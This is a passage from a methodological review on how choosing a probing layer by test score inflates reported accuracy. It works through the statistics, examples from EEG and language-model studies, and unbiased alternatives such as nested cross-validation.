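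This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of being an encoder, because the image and language experiments also differ in their data, labels and preprocessing. In addition, three of the four image families are encoders trained to classify images or to produce general image features, but the fourth learns partly by predicting the next patch. Someone probing a text encoder for a safety property can't assume that the last layer is best just because it often is in image models.

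## How choosing the layer on test data inflates the reported score

Skean et al. and Odonnat et al. both picked their best layers by test score, so the gains they report for those layers are safest to treat as upper bounds. Luck with the test examples usually raises the winning layer's score in a sweep, and a probe at that layer will tend to do worse on new examples.

This selection bias is about a tenth of a percentage point in some sweeps, but in others it is large enough to change whether an intermediate layer or the last layer scores higher.

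### The highest of many noisy scores

Write the test accuracy at layer l as

s(l) = μ(l) + e(l)

where μ(l) is the accuracy the probe would reach on an unlimited supply of similar examples, and e(l) is the luck of this particular test set. If the researcher fixed the layer in advance, the luck averages out to zero over many possible test sets. Its typical size is the standard error, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/n) for n test examples. With 500 examples and a true accuracy of 0.80, σ is √(0.16/500) = 0.018.

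Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 0.80. Every layer is then an equally good choice, but a researcher who reports the highest test score reports 0.80 plus the largest of 32 sampling errors, which is almost certainly positive.

Choosing the higher test score inflates the result even when two layers are equally good. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the difference between them. The errors in the scores average zero in the long run, but the size of the difference can't be negative, so adding half of it raises the reported score on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, half the difference averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Reporting the higher score therefore overstates accuracy by 0.010 on average.

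For K layers, the highest error is x when one of the K errors equals x and the other K − 1 are smaller. Averaging over all values of x gives the expected highest error, in units of σ:

m(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative function. The result is 1.63 for 12 layers, 2.07 for 32 and 2.43 for 80. With 32 equally good layers, the expected bias is 2.07 × 0.018 = 0.037, so the researcher would report an accuracy of about 0.84 instead of 0.80.

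Independent errors are unrealistic, though, because probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong. To allow for that, split each layer's luck into a part c that all layers share and a part u(l) of its own, both with standard deviation σ:

e(l) = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · u(l)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers. The shared part moves the whole layer curve up or down. It can't affect which layer wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the layers' own parts compete, so the expected bias is

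bias = m(K) · σ · √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls from 0.037 to 0.012.

At an accuracy of 0.80, a correlation of 0.9 means that exactly one of two layers' probes is right on 3.2% of the examples, or 16 out of 500. If d is this share, the bias for equally good layers is m(K) · √(d/2n). A researcher can count d directly from the sweep. Using one value of d for all pairs is a simplification, because distant layers will disagree more often than neighbouring ones.

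The argument applies to anything the researcher picks by test score. Searching three token positions and five regularisation strengths at each of 32 layers gives 480 candidates. The table shows the expected bias when all candidates have a true accuracy of 0.80.

| Test examples | Standard error | 32 layers, independent errors | 32 layers, correlation 0.9 | 480 candidates, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
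| 100 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Trying fifteen times as many candidates raises the bias by less than 50%, because m(K) grows very slowly. The size of the test set matters much more. A search over token positions probably adds more bias than an equally long search over regularisation strengths, because probes on different tokens read different vectors, while probes with similar strengths make nearly the same predictions.

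Statisticians knew about this selection bias long before layer sweeps became common. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006), Varma and Simon tuned classifiers on simulated data in which the two classes did not differ. The cross-validated error at the best settings was often well below 50%, although the tuned classifiers did no better than guessing on new data.

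### When one layer is clearly better

The calculation so far assumes that all layers are equally good, which is the worst case for a given number of layers and amount of noise. A layer that is much better than the others doesn't need luck to win. For two layers whose true accuracies differ by δ, the winner's expected luck is

bias = s · φ(δ/s), with s = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

where s is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. With 500 examples and a correlation of 0.9, s is 0.008. Two equally good layers give a bias of 0.003. If one layer is truly two percentage points better, the bias is only about 0.0001.

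With independent errors, the standard deviation s of the difference between the two layers' measured scores is 0.025. The bias is then 0.010 for tied layers, 0.007 for a two-point lead and 0.001 for a five-point lead. So we can learn little from the size of a lead without comparing it with s.

The same reasoning applies to a whole sweep. If ten layers form a plateau far above the other 22, only those ten have a realistic chance of scoring highest, so the bias is that of a ten-layer sweep. m(K) is then 1.54 instead of the 2.07 for all 32 layers.

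The inflation also disappears when every layer is nearly perfect, because σ shrinks as accuracy approaches 1. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for biased language, reports one test condition in which AUROC was close to 1 at every depth of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

### A peak that cannot lose

The last layer is one of the candidates in a full sweep. The highest test score can therefore equal the last layer's score or exceed it, but it can't be lower:

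max over l of s(l) ≥ s(L).

Any study that picks the peak layer on test data will find that the peak scores at least as well as the last layer, for any model and property. Suppose again that 32 layers are equally good. The last layer scores highest in only one sweep out of 32, so in 97% of sweeps some earlier layer appears to beat it. On average, this false advantage equals the selection bias, which is 0.037 or 0.012 with 500 examples.

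Finding that some intermediate layer beats the last one is therefore weak evidence by itself, even if it happens in almost every model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* reports that the last layer was never the best in eight combinations tested under harder conditions. GPT-2 Small and BERT-base have 12 layers each. If all 12 were equally good, the last layer would still have a (11/12)^8, or about 50%, chance of never being the best in eight independent sweeps.

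In the same sweeps, the best layer was the first or second in five of the eight combinations. If all layers were equally good, a cluster that large would occur in fewer than 1% of cases. That percentage is somewhat too low, because the cluster was noticed only after the results were in, and sweeps on the same model aren't fully independent. Still, the location of the peaks is stronger evidence about depth than their absence from the last layer. The best layers also beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC, and luck is a less likely explanation for the larger gains.

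Comparing the last layer with another layer is more informative when the last layer could win. It can't beat a layer chosen for having the best test score, but it did beat a layer at 60% depth for Llama 3 1B in Odonnat and colleagues' study. The layer can also be chosen using other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chose it by cross-validation on the training set.

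### Brain-signal models: a large bias

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how a sweep's results change when the choice is made on validation data instead of test data. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG foundation models are networks trained on large collections of these recordings, much as language models are trained on text.

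The study's researchers began with their own model, which performed badly. A probe on its output had an AUROC of 0.507 for telling which of two movements a person was imagining. A much simpler method, which measures signal strength in five frequency bands, reached 0.741. When they probed every internal stage of the model, an early one reached 0.708, so later stages had made the imagined movement harder to read. They then probed five public models in the same way.

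At each stage, which corresponds roughly to a layer, they averaged the token vectors, standardised the coordinates on the training data and fitted a logistic regression. They did this for six models on three benchmarks, once with the trained weights and once with random weights. That makes 36 combinations. For each one, they defined four quantities:

ŝ = the stage with the highest validation score

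R = test(ŝ)

G = test(ŝ) − test(output)

π = max over s of test(s) − test(ŝ)

R is the reported score. The gap G is the chosen stage's score minus the output's score, and it can be negative because the stage was chosen without using the test data. The selection penalty π is how much higher the score would have been if the stage had been chosen on the test data.

Choosing the stage on test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of the 36 combinations, the intermediate stage chosen on test data scored higher than the output, but the one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 lower. For LuMamba, one of the public models, the intermediate stage's score on an Alzheimer's benchmark was 0.006 above the output's when chosen on test data and 0.139 below it when chosen on validation data.

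The published results also show how much the penalty varied between benchmarks. The last two columns count combinations out of 12.

| Benchmark | Test recordings (five-second windows) | Mean penalty | Largest penalty | Gap reversed | Gap above 0.01 on validation choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 | 5 | 5 |
| BCI IV 2a (four imagined movements) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 2 | 3 |
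| Lee2019 (two imagined movements) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 2 | 3 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total penalty. Without it, the average drops from 0.034 to 0.013. BCI IV 2a is scored by accuracy and the other two benchmarks by AUROC, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but APAVA, with the smallest test set, has by far the largest penalty.

Intermediate stages still had an advantage in 11 combinations when the stage was chosen without using test data. The largest gap, 0.202, was in the researchers' own model on Lee2019. The same network with random weights had a gap of 0.183, so most of the effect comes from the architecture rather than from training. Five of the 11 combinations used networks with random weights.

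Those two Lee2019 results also dominate the overall average. In the other 34 combinations, the average gap is +0.033 when the stage is chosen on test data and −0.003 when it is chosen on validation data. The average advantage of intermediate stages in these 34 combinations therefore comes entirely from choosing on the test data.

### What the penalty measures

The penalty is not purely a measure of test luck. If μ* is the true score of the best stage, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

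E[π] = (E[max over s of test(s)] − μ*) + (μ* − E[μ(ŝ)]).

Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowers the reported score for two reasons. It removes the inflation in the test-chosen score, and it can cause a real loss if a worse layer scores best on the validation data. If all layers are equally good, there is no real loss and the whole drop is selection bias. If the layers differ a lot and the validation set is small, the real loss can be large.

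On APAVA, the second part is probably substantial. If the 159 test windows were independent and evenly divided between patients and healthy people, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. Even if all twelve stages were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would add only about 0.04 to the highest score, roughly half the average penalty.

But the windows are not independent, because they come from only four people. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 600 EEG segments from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the aim is to predict results for new people. With four people in the test set, one unusual person can change the whole curve. The validation set contains different people, so its best stage may be a poor one for the test set. The penalty was smallest on Lee2019, where the same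 people appear in the training and test halves. But Lee2019 also has the most test windows, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

Choosing the layer on validation data removes the upward bias, but the chosen layer and its score can still vary between runs. Jeon and colleagues twice measured how much pretraining improved the probe score of a model called LUNA on APAVA. The improvement was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because the validation scores of several stages were nearly tied and the two runs picked different stages.

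These numbers don't apply directly to language models, which have different architectures and usually much larger test sets, but dependent examples are a problem there too. If related prompts in Tsatsos's main dataset tend to be easy or hard together at a given layer, chance will inflate the best layer's score more than it would with 450 independent prompts.

### Language models: smaller biases

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured the selection bias for spelling probes. The experiments covered 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and eleven tasks, such as predicting a word's last letter or its number of letters. Each task had 800 examples, and the sweep covered 12 evenly spaced layers, including the embedding.

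They divided the examples into three folds, with all examples of a given word in the same fold. For each fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds and recorded its accuracy on the third. They compared the average of these three accuracies with the peak of the ordinary layer curve. The peak was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

This agrees well with the formula. For 800 examples, a true accuracy of 0.80 and 12 equally good layers, the formula gives a bias of 0.023 if the layers' errors are independent and 0.007 if their correlation is 0.9. The bias should be even smaller for tasks with a clear best layer or an accuracy close to 1.

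The researchers point out that they did not fully separate choosing the layer from scoring it. With three folds, A, B and C, they chose the layer for A using the accuracies on B and C, but the probe they scored on B had trained on A and C. The labels in A therefore had some influence on the choice. The true bias could be a little larger than the measured one, though the overlap is unlikely to hide a large effect.

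A second language-model check doesn't cover layer choice, though it appears to. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 11 models, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They report the best layer for each model, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97.

To check for selection bias, they ran a nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop scores them on data not used in the inner loop. According to the main text, the inner loop chose both the layer and the number of dimensions to which they reduced each activation vector before classifying it. But the appendix lists only the number of dimensions, from 1 to 16, as a setting in the search. The check as documented there therefore doesn't test the choice of layer.

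Cho and colleagues' comparison also doesn't directly test bias from choosing the number of dimensions, because they compared the nested score with the score for a fixed eight dimensions, not with the highest score in the search. The fixed setting scored 0.005 higher than the nested search in Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower in GPT-2-Large. GPT-2-Large did best with three dimensions in another experiment, which explains its lower score with eight.

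Their conclusion that selection doesn't inflate the scores may still be nearly right for layers. If each of the 817 questions supplies one correct and one incorrect answer, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.007. Picking the best of 28 equally good layers would then inflate the score by 0.014 if the layers' errors were independent, and by less than 0.005 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. A bias of that size wouldn't threaten the finding that probes can detect correctness.

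### Why a flat top doesn't rule out bias

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) used a probe to look for signs that the model is about to predict the next token badly, beyond what its confidence already reveals. He scored the probe by its rank correlation with the model's loss, after removing the effects of confidence and of the activation vector's size. The top three layers in each model differed by less than 0.015 on this score, and he concluded that this limits how much choosing the best one could inflate the result.

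The top three scores can be close together and still all be too high. With 32 equally good layers, independent errors and 500 examples, the highest accuracy would on average be 0.037 too high, but only about 0.012 above the third highest. A small difference among the top scores means that it hardly matters which of those layers we read, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate.

Repeating the sweep with new random seeds doesn't solve the problem either. Carmichael first used one seed to find candidate layers and then seven new seeds to choose among them. New seeds change the probe's starting weights but not the examples, so a layer that happens to do well on those examples still gets an inflated score.

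His separate test split is better evidence. At the chosen layers, nine of twelve models scored lower on the test split than on the validation data, and the other three scored higher by at most 0.006. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 4.3% of the validation score. The largest was 14.1%, in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Some of this is noise, since the test scores average only three seeds, but the drop in most models is consistent with a small selection bias.

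The bias was too small to affect Carmichael's main finding that some models have a much weaker signal than others. On the test split, the correlation was 0.255 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, a larger gap than luck in choosing the layer could plausibly explain.

Choosing the best layer sometimes raises the score very little. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) decided in advance to read three models at about 44% depth. They later swept ten depths for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. Averaged over the concepts, the AUROC at the planned layer was within 0.004 of the AUROC at the best depth in every model. Some of that difference may be luck in favour of the best depth. Fixing the layer in advance therefore lowered the AUROC very little and avoided the bias of choosing it on test data.

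### Comparisons with unequal numbers of candidates

Selection bias matters more when the difference a study is trying to establish is small. An inflation of 0.01 doesn't affect the claim that a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 works better than chance, but it is as large as the entire gain of about one point that Odonnat and colleagues found for the best residual-stream layer. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), Cawley and Talbot found that, in machine learning more generally, selection bias can be as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms.

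The bias is most misleading when one side of a comparison has had many more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 32 layers with 500 test examples and compares the best probe with a classifier that reads only the text and has no settings to tune. If both have a true accuracy of 0.80, the probe will appear more accurate by 0.012 to 0.037.

Differences in depth between models matter less. For equally good layers, m(K) is 1.95 for the 24 layers of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.43 for the 80 layers of the largest. With 500 examples and an accuracy of 0.80, luck inflates the deeper model's score by an extra 0.009 if errors are independent and 0.003 if their correlation is 0.9. The difference is small, but it always favours the deeper model, which is usually also the larger one, so it could create a slight trend with model size where none exists.

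Acharya and colleagues had this problem in their preliminary work. They took the highest score from every fourth layer, so deeper models had more layers to choose from. They then switched to 12 layers for every model and chose the layer on separate folds. Average accuracies in one version of their tasks changed by between −0.021 and +0.004, partly because they also changed how they fitted the probes. With the new method, the bias did not consistently increase with depth, so it couldn't explain why larger models scored better.

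Comparing two models can be unfair even when both have the same number of candidate layers. If accuracy peaks sharply at one layer in the first model but is nearly level across many layers in the second, luck will raise the second model's score more. The inflation also depends on the probes' true accuracy. With 500 test examples, the standard error is 0.010 for a true accuracy of 0.95 and 0.018 for 0.80. Choosing among the same 32 layers on test data would therefore raise the weaker probe's score more and make the difference between the two look too small.

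Averaging over many tasks reduces the bias only if the researcher chooses the layer after averaging. Suppose there are 24 tasks with 500 examples each, and 32 equally good layers with independent errors. If the researcher picks one layer by its average score over all tasks, the standard error of that average is almost five times smaller than for one task, so the bias falls from 0.037 to about 0.008. If they instead pick the best layer for each task and then average the winning scores, each of those scores is too high by about 0.037, and so is their average. Adding more tasks would make that average more precise but wouldn't reduce its bias.

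## Ways to choose a layer without using test labels

A researcher can avoid selection bias by choosing the layer with one set of labels and scoring the final probe with another, or by choosing the layer without any labels. The table lists six ways to do this for a 32-layer model with a single regularisation strength. The counts of probe fits include the final probe.

| Procedure | Probe fits | Labels that choose the layer |
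|---|---|---|
| Single validation split | 33 | A validation set |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 161 | The training set |
| Nested cross-validation (five outer folds, three inner) | 582 | All labelled data, in rotation |
| Fixed depth | 1 | None |
| Label-free measure | 1 | None |
| Bayesian search with eight trials | 9 | A validation set |

Fitting even 582 logistic regressions usually takes little compute compared with running the model, so the number of labels matters more than the number of fits.

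### A single validation split

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used a single split to test whether a model's activations predict upcoming events in a story it is writing. They worked with four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters and went through these steps for each:

1. Divide 500 generated stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, keeping all samples from a story together.
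2. Train a separate logistic regression for each layer, each of three types of event and each distance into the future.
3. Average each layer's validation scores over event types and distances, and fix the layer with the highest average.
4. Score the probes at that layer on the test stories.

Averaging scores across event types before choosing a layer makes the choice less noisy, but the chosen layer may not be the best for any single type. To steer a model towards social events, Jung and colleagues later chose a layer again, using only the validation score for predicting whether the next event would be social.

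The main weakness of a single split is that the validation set may be too small, and related examples make it smaller than it looks. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective number of independent examples:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where N is the number of examples, m is the average size of a group of related examples and r is the correlation within a group. Take 500 validation prompts in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 167 independent prompts, and the standard error of an accuracy of 0.80 rises from 0.018 to 0.031.

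Choosing a layer is even harder when one label is rare. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call external tools, chose layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. For one model, Qwen, the validation set contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. If the two count equally, classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by 0.25, so a single response can determine which layer is chosen. The researchers warn that even narrow confidence intervals are weak evidence here, because they come from resampling the same few responses.

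A layer chosen on validation data can also perform poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-block model, for two lie-detection probes. Both probes were weak or close to chance on most evaluations. For their main results, the researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, which they chose with role-play data. This didn't clearly fix the problem, since the later layers scored higher in only five of the ten published comparisons.

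### Cross-validation on the training set

Cross-validation gets more out of scarce labels, because every training example helps to choose the layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. Their procedure was:

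1. Divide the training data into five folds, with both members of each pair in the same fold. A deception pair, for example, contains the same fact after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive.
2. At each of the 32 layers, fit a difference-of-means probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, rotating until every fold has been the fifth.
3. Choose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC.
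4. Fit the final probes at that layer and score them on separate test data.

A difference-of-means probe uses the weights

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activation vectors of the examples with and without the behaviour. It needs no iterative training, which is why the researchers used it for the sweep.

Putting the two texts of a pair in different folds would distort the scores. In a deception pair, the texts share a fact but have opposite labels, so a probe that had memorised the deceptive text could misclassify the honest one.

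The table compares the cross-validated AUROC at each chosen layer with the score of the same kind of probe on test examples from the same source.

| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.928 |

The test score is higher than the cross-validated score in one case, lower in another and equal in the third. Choosing among 32 layers therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the cross-validated scores much, though three comparisons are too few to rule out a bias of around 0.01.

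The procedure finds a good layer for the probe used in the sweep, which may not be the probe used later. Bajwa and Poesio tested five kinds of probe at each chosen layer, but they chose the layer with a difference-of-means probe on averaged tokens. They acknowledge that this slightly favours difference-of-means probes. A sweep with different pooling might also have picked a different layer. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe reached a test AUROC of 0.976 on the last token, compared with 0.928 on averaged tokens.

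One way is to choose the layer and the probe's other settings together. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried every combination of layer, four pooling methods and three regularisation strengths, and picked the one with the best score in five-fold grouped cross-validation. For a 32-layer model, that means 384 candidates and 1,920 fits. All five models in the study ended up with C = 0.01, the strongest regularisation tested, which is a reason to widen the range, since even stronger regularisation might have worked better.

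The highest cross-validated score is partly due to luck, because the layer was chosen for having that score, so the study also reports a score on 152 separate code samples. Researchers who can't set aside a test set need nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the layer and an outer loop scores that choice on held-out data.

### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data once, without influencing the layer of the probe that it scores. With five outer and three inner folds, it works like this:

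1. **Outer loop.** Set aside one of the five outer folds and don't use it until step 4.
2. **Inner loop.** Divide the other four outer folds into three inner folds. At every layer, train on two inner folds and score on the third, rotating through all three. Choose the layer with the best average score.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all the data in the four outer folds.
4. Score this probe once on the outer fold set aside in step 1.
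5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, then average the five scores.

Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as

K_o × (K_i × |Λ| + 1)

where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of candidates. For 32 layers, this gives 5 × (3 × 32 + 1) = 485 fits. Searching five regularisation strengths as well raises the number of candidates to 160 and the number of fits to 2,405.

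Those 485 fits produce a score but no single probe to use, because the five outer rounds may choose different layers. To get the final probe, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all the data and refits at the winning layer, which takes another 97 fits. The nested score estimates how well this whole procedure, rather than any particular layer, works on new examples. The five chosen layers are also worth reporting. Choices of 14, 15, 15, 16 and 17 suggest that neighboring layers work about equally well, while choices of 3, 9, 15, 22 and 30 suggest that the data don't show which layer is best.

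With 100 examples, each inner probe trains on only about 53, and the best layer for 53 examples may not be the best for 100. Related examples also have to stay in the same fold in both loops. In their nested check, Cho and colleagues kept related examples together in the outer loop but used ordinary stratified folds, which only balance the labels, in the inner loop. The outer score is still fair, but the inner loop may select settings that do well by recognising related examples.

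Every choice that depends on the data has to be made inside the nested cross-validation loops. Picking the layer from a sweep over the full dataset and then using nested cross-validation only for the regularisation strength does not remove the original bias. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, choosing the input features on the full dataset gave an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them inside the loops gave 51.7%. Picking one of 32 layers on the full dataset is the same mistake, though it allows much less overfitting than picking from a large number of features.

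*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a useful safeguard for small datasets. Its probes had 8,192 inputs per prompt but only 100 prompts, so they could fit any labels perfectly. The researchers chose the regularisation strength by nested cross-validation, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what scores meaningless labels produce.

A test at one layer doesn't account for having searched many layers. To correct for this, a researcher can run the full sweep on each of the 200 shuffled datasets, record the highest score at any layer, and compare those values with the highest score on the real data. If the real score is higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Doing this with the nested procedure above would take 97,000 fits, which is still feasible with only 100 examples.

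### A fixed depth

Choosing a layer before seeing any results requires no labels and means fitting only one probe, but it is hard to know which layer to choose.

Odonnat and colleagues propose reading language models at 60% depth, from the normalised vector just before the feedforward network. This improved accuracy over the last layer's residual stream by an average of 2.4 percentage points and helped in 21 of 24 tasks. It achieved 86% of the gain possible from picking the best layer and place in the block separately for each model.

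The rule helps little on the residual stream, where reading at the same depth gained half a point on average, or about 17% of the best possible gain, and made results worse for one model.

The 86% was also measured on the same data used to choose the rule. Odonnat and colleagues chose both the normalised vector and the 60% depth after looking at test accuracy for the same nine models and 24 tasks. They fitted one depth to all the models at once, so luck with particular test examples probably inflated the result very little. It is much less certain that the rule works for other model families and properties.

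Their published results allow a rough check of the rule. Someone who had derived it from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 alone would have chosen 50% depth, but Qwen3 did best at about 70%. The flat accuracy curves suggest that using 50% for Qwen3 would have reduced accuracy only slightly on average, though the loss could be larger on a particular task.

An independent test would need model families and labels that were not used to derive the rule, including labels for safety properties such as deception. The researchers would have to fix the depth, the rounding formula, the place in the block and the pooling method in advance. They should then compare the rule with the last layer and with a layer chosen by cross-validation on the same training labels. The comparison with cross-validation matters more in practice, because most people would otherwise use that method.

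### Measures that need no labels

A label-free measure describes the activations themselves. In a 2025 conference talk, Skean and colleagues recommended computing the prompt entropy at each layer on unlabelled text and choosing the layer where it is lowest. They said this improves performance by 5–10% without any training.

The supporting evidence comes mainly from Pythia-410M. Skean and colleagues used three correlation coefficients to compare several measures with the average task score at each layer. They describe all the relationships as strong and most as inverse, so layers with lower entropy tended to have higher scores. The three strongest measures were curvature, which is how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns, and two measures of whether the vectors stay similar when the text contains typing errors. Prompt entropy ranked below these three. In BERT, two other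 measures had the strongest relationships.

A strong correlation across layers is fairly weak evidence, because Pythia-410M has only 24 blocks and neighbouring layers are similar, so two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy someone loses by reading the lowest-entropy layer instead of the best one. Entropy can drop just because a few token vectors are very large, as in the earlier ten-token example.

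*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses the same measure in the opposite direction, choosing a layer with high entropy past the middle of the model. The layer is for speculative decoding, in which a predictor that needs little compute drafts several tokens for the full model to check, so the best layer may well differ from the best one for a probe. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study found that entropy started high, dropped sharply and then rose to a peak around layer 27. The lowest-entropy layer in such a model could be quite early, far from the middle layers that the lowest-entropy rule is supposed to find.

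*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) considers two more rules, choosing the layer with the smallest curvature and choosing the one with the highest intrinsic dimension. The earlier comparison showed that high intrinsic dimension and low prompt entropy can occur in the same layer, but the rules may still pick different layers. Without labels, a user can't tell which of these plausible measures works.

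A more basic limitation is that a label-free measure gives the same layer for every property of the same text. Li and Subramani's sweep found that a word's dictionary form was easiest to read near the bottom of the model, while its inflection was about equally easy to read at every layer. No label-free measure could have shown this difference.

Training a linear probe requires labels, and you can use the same labels to choose the layer by cross-validation. Label-free measures make more sense for clustering or search, where there may be no labels. They could also narrow down which layers to test when a full sweep would take too much compute.

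The talk also advised testing layers between 20% and 70% depth. That is a sensible starting range, but the best layers for truth in Qwen2.5 3B and 72B were at 75% and 80%, so the search should continue if the score is still rising at 70%.

### Automated search

When each probe is expensive to train, a search can skip most of the layers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used Bayesian optimisation to decide where to attach a small neural network that flags made-up names, dates and citations. The search works as follows:

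1. Train and validate a probe at a few random layers.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a smooth statistical model that predicts the score at every untried layer and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train a probe at the layer with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far.
4. Update the Gaussian process and repeat until the budget runs out, then choose the layer with the best score.

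If the predicted score at a layer has mean m and standard deviation s, and the best score so far is b, the expected improvement is

EI = (m − b) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

where Φ and φ are the cumulative function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.82. A layer with a predicted score of 0.82 ± 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.004, while one at 0.80 ± 0.04 has 0.008. The search tries the second layer next, because its greater uncertainty leaves more room for a large gain.

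Liang and Wang trained probes at no more than eight layers, starting with three random layers and then adding five. Their default had been 95% depth, or layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the search chose layer 22. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it chose layer 29, but that model has only 28 blocks, so either the layers were counted differently or the number is a mistake.

They didn't compare these choices with a full sweep, so it isn't clear how close the chosen layers are to the best one. They do prove that their kind of search approaches the best layer as the number of trials grows without limit, but with 32 layers, 32 trials are enough to test every one. The proof is also for a different rule for picking the next layer than the one their algorithm uses. Their search maximises probe performance minus a penalty for disturbing the language model, and this penalty doesn't apply to an ordinary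 probe, which only reads activations.

Trying every fourth layer of a 32-layer model also takes eight trials, and it leaves every layer except the first within two layers of a tested one. A Bayesian search should have to beat that baseline. For linear probes on stored activations, a full sweep takes so little compute that neither shortcut is necessary.

### Breaking ties on a plateau

Several layers will often score almost the same, whatever the selection procedure. In Carmichael's sweep of Qwen 2.5 14B, the top three layers differed by 0.0005, far too little to rank them. A tie-breaking rule keeps the choice from depending on chance, if the researcher sets it before looking at the test data.

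A common choice is the one-standard-error rule. It treats every layer within one standard error of the top score as tied, then picks the simplest option, which here usually means the earliest layer. Because every layer is scored on the same examples, the relevant standard error is that of the difference between two layers. For accuracy it is roughly

SE = √(d/n)

where n is the number of validation examples and d is the share of them on which exactly one of the two probes is right.

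Suppose layer 17 scores highest, with 415 of 500 examples correct, while layer 11 gets 412 and layer 9 gets 408. Suppose also that when layer 17's probe is compared with either of the other two, exactly one of the pair is right on 15 examples. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 0.008. Layer 11 counts as tied because it is 0.006 behind, but layer 9 is 0.014 behind and does not. Using the standard error of a single score, 0.017, would have counted layer 9 as tied too. For AUROC, the researcher can estimate the standard error by repeatedly resampling the validation examples and recalculating the difference.

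The rule fails when scores reach their maximum. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception sweep, layers 12 and 13 had an AUROC of exactly 1.000, and all layers from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. When two layers classify every example correctly, the estimated standard error of their difference is zero, although the true uncertainty isn't. A fixed tolerance of 0.005 would have treated all ten layers as tied. A harder validation set would separate them better.

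When several layers tie, picking the earliest saves compute if a monitor can stop an input before the remaining blocks run. If saving compute doesn't matter, the middle of the plateau is safer, because the neighboring layers score about as well and a mistake in layer numbering does little harm.

### What to report

Readers can judge a chosen layer only if they know how the researcher found it. A paper should report:

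- **The candidates.** List every layer, token position, pooling method and regularisation strength in the search, and explain how the layers are numbered. Restrictions count too. Carmichael, for example, limited most of his shortlist to the first 80% of each model's depth.
- **The selection data.** Give the number of examples in each class, the way related examples were grouped, and the tie-breaking rule.
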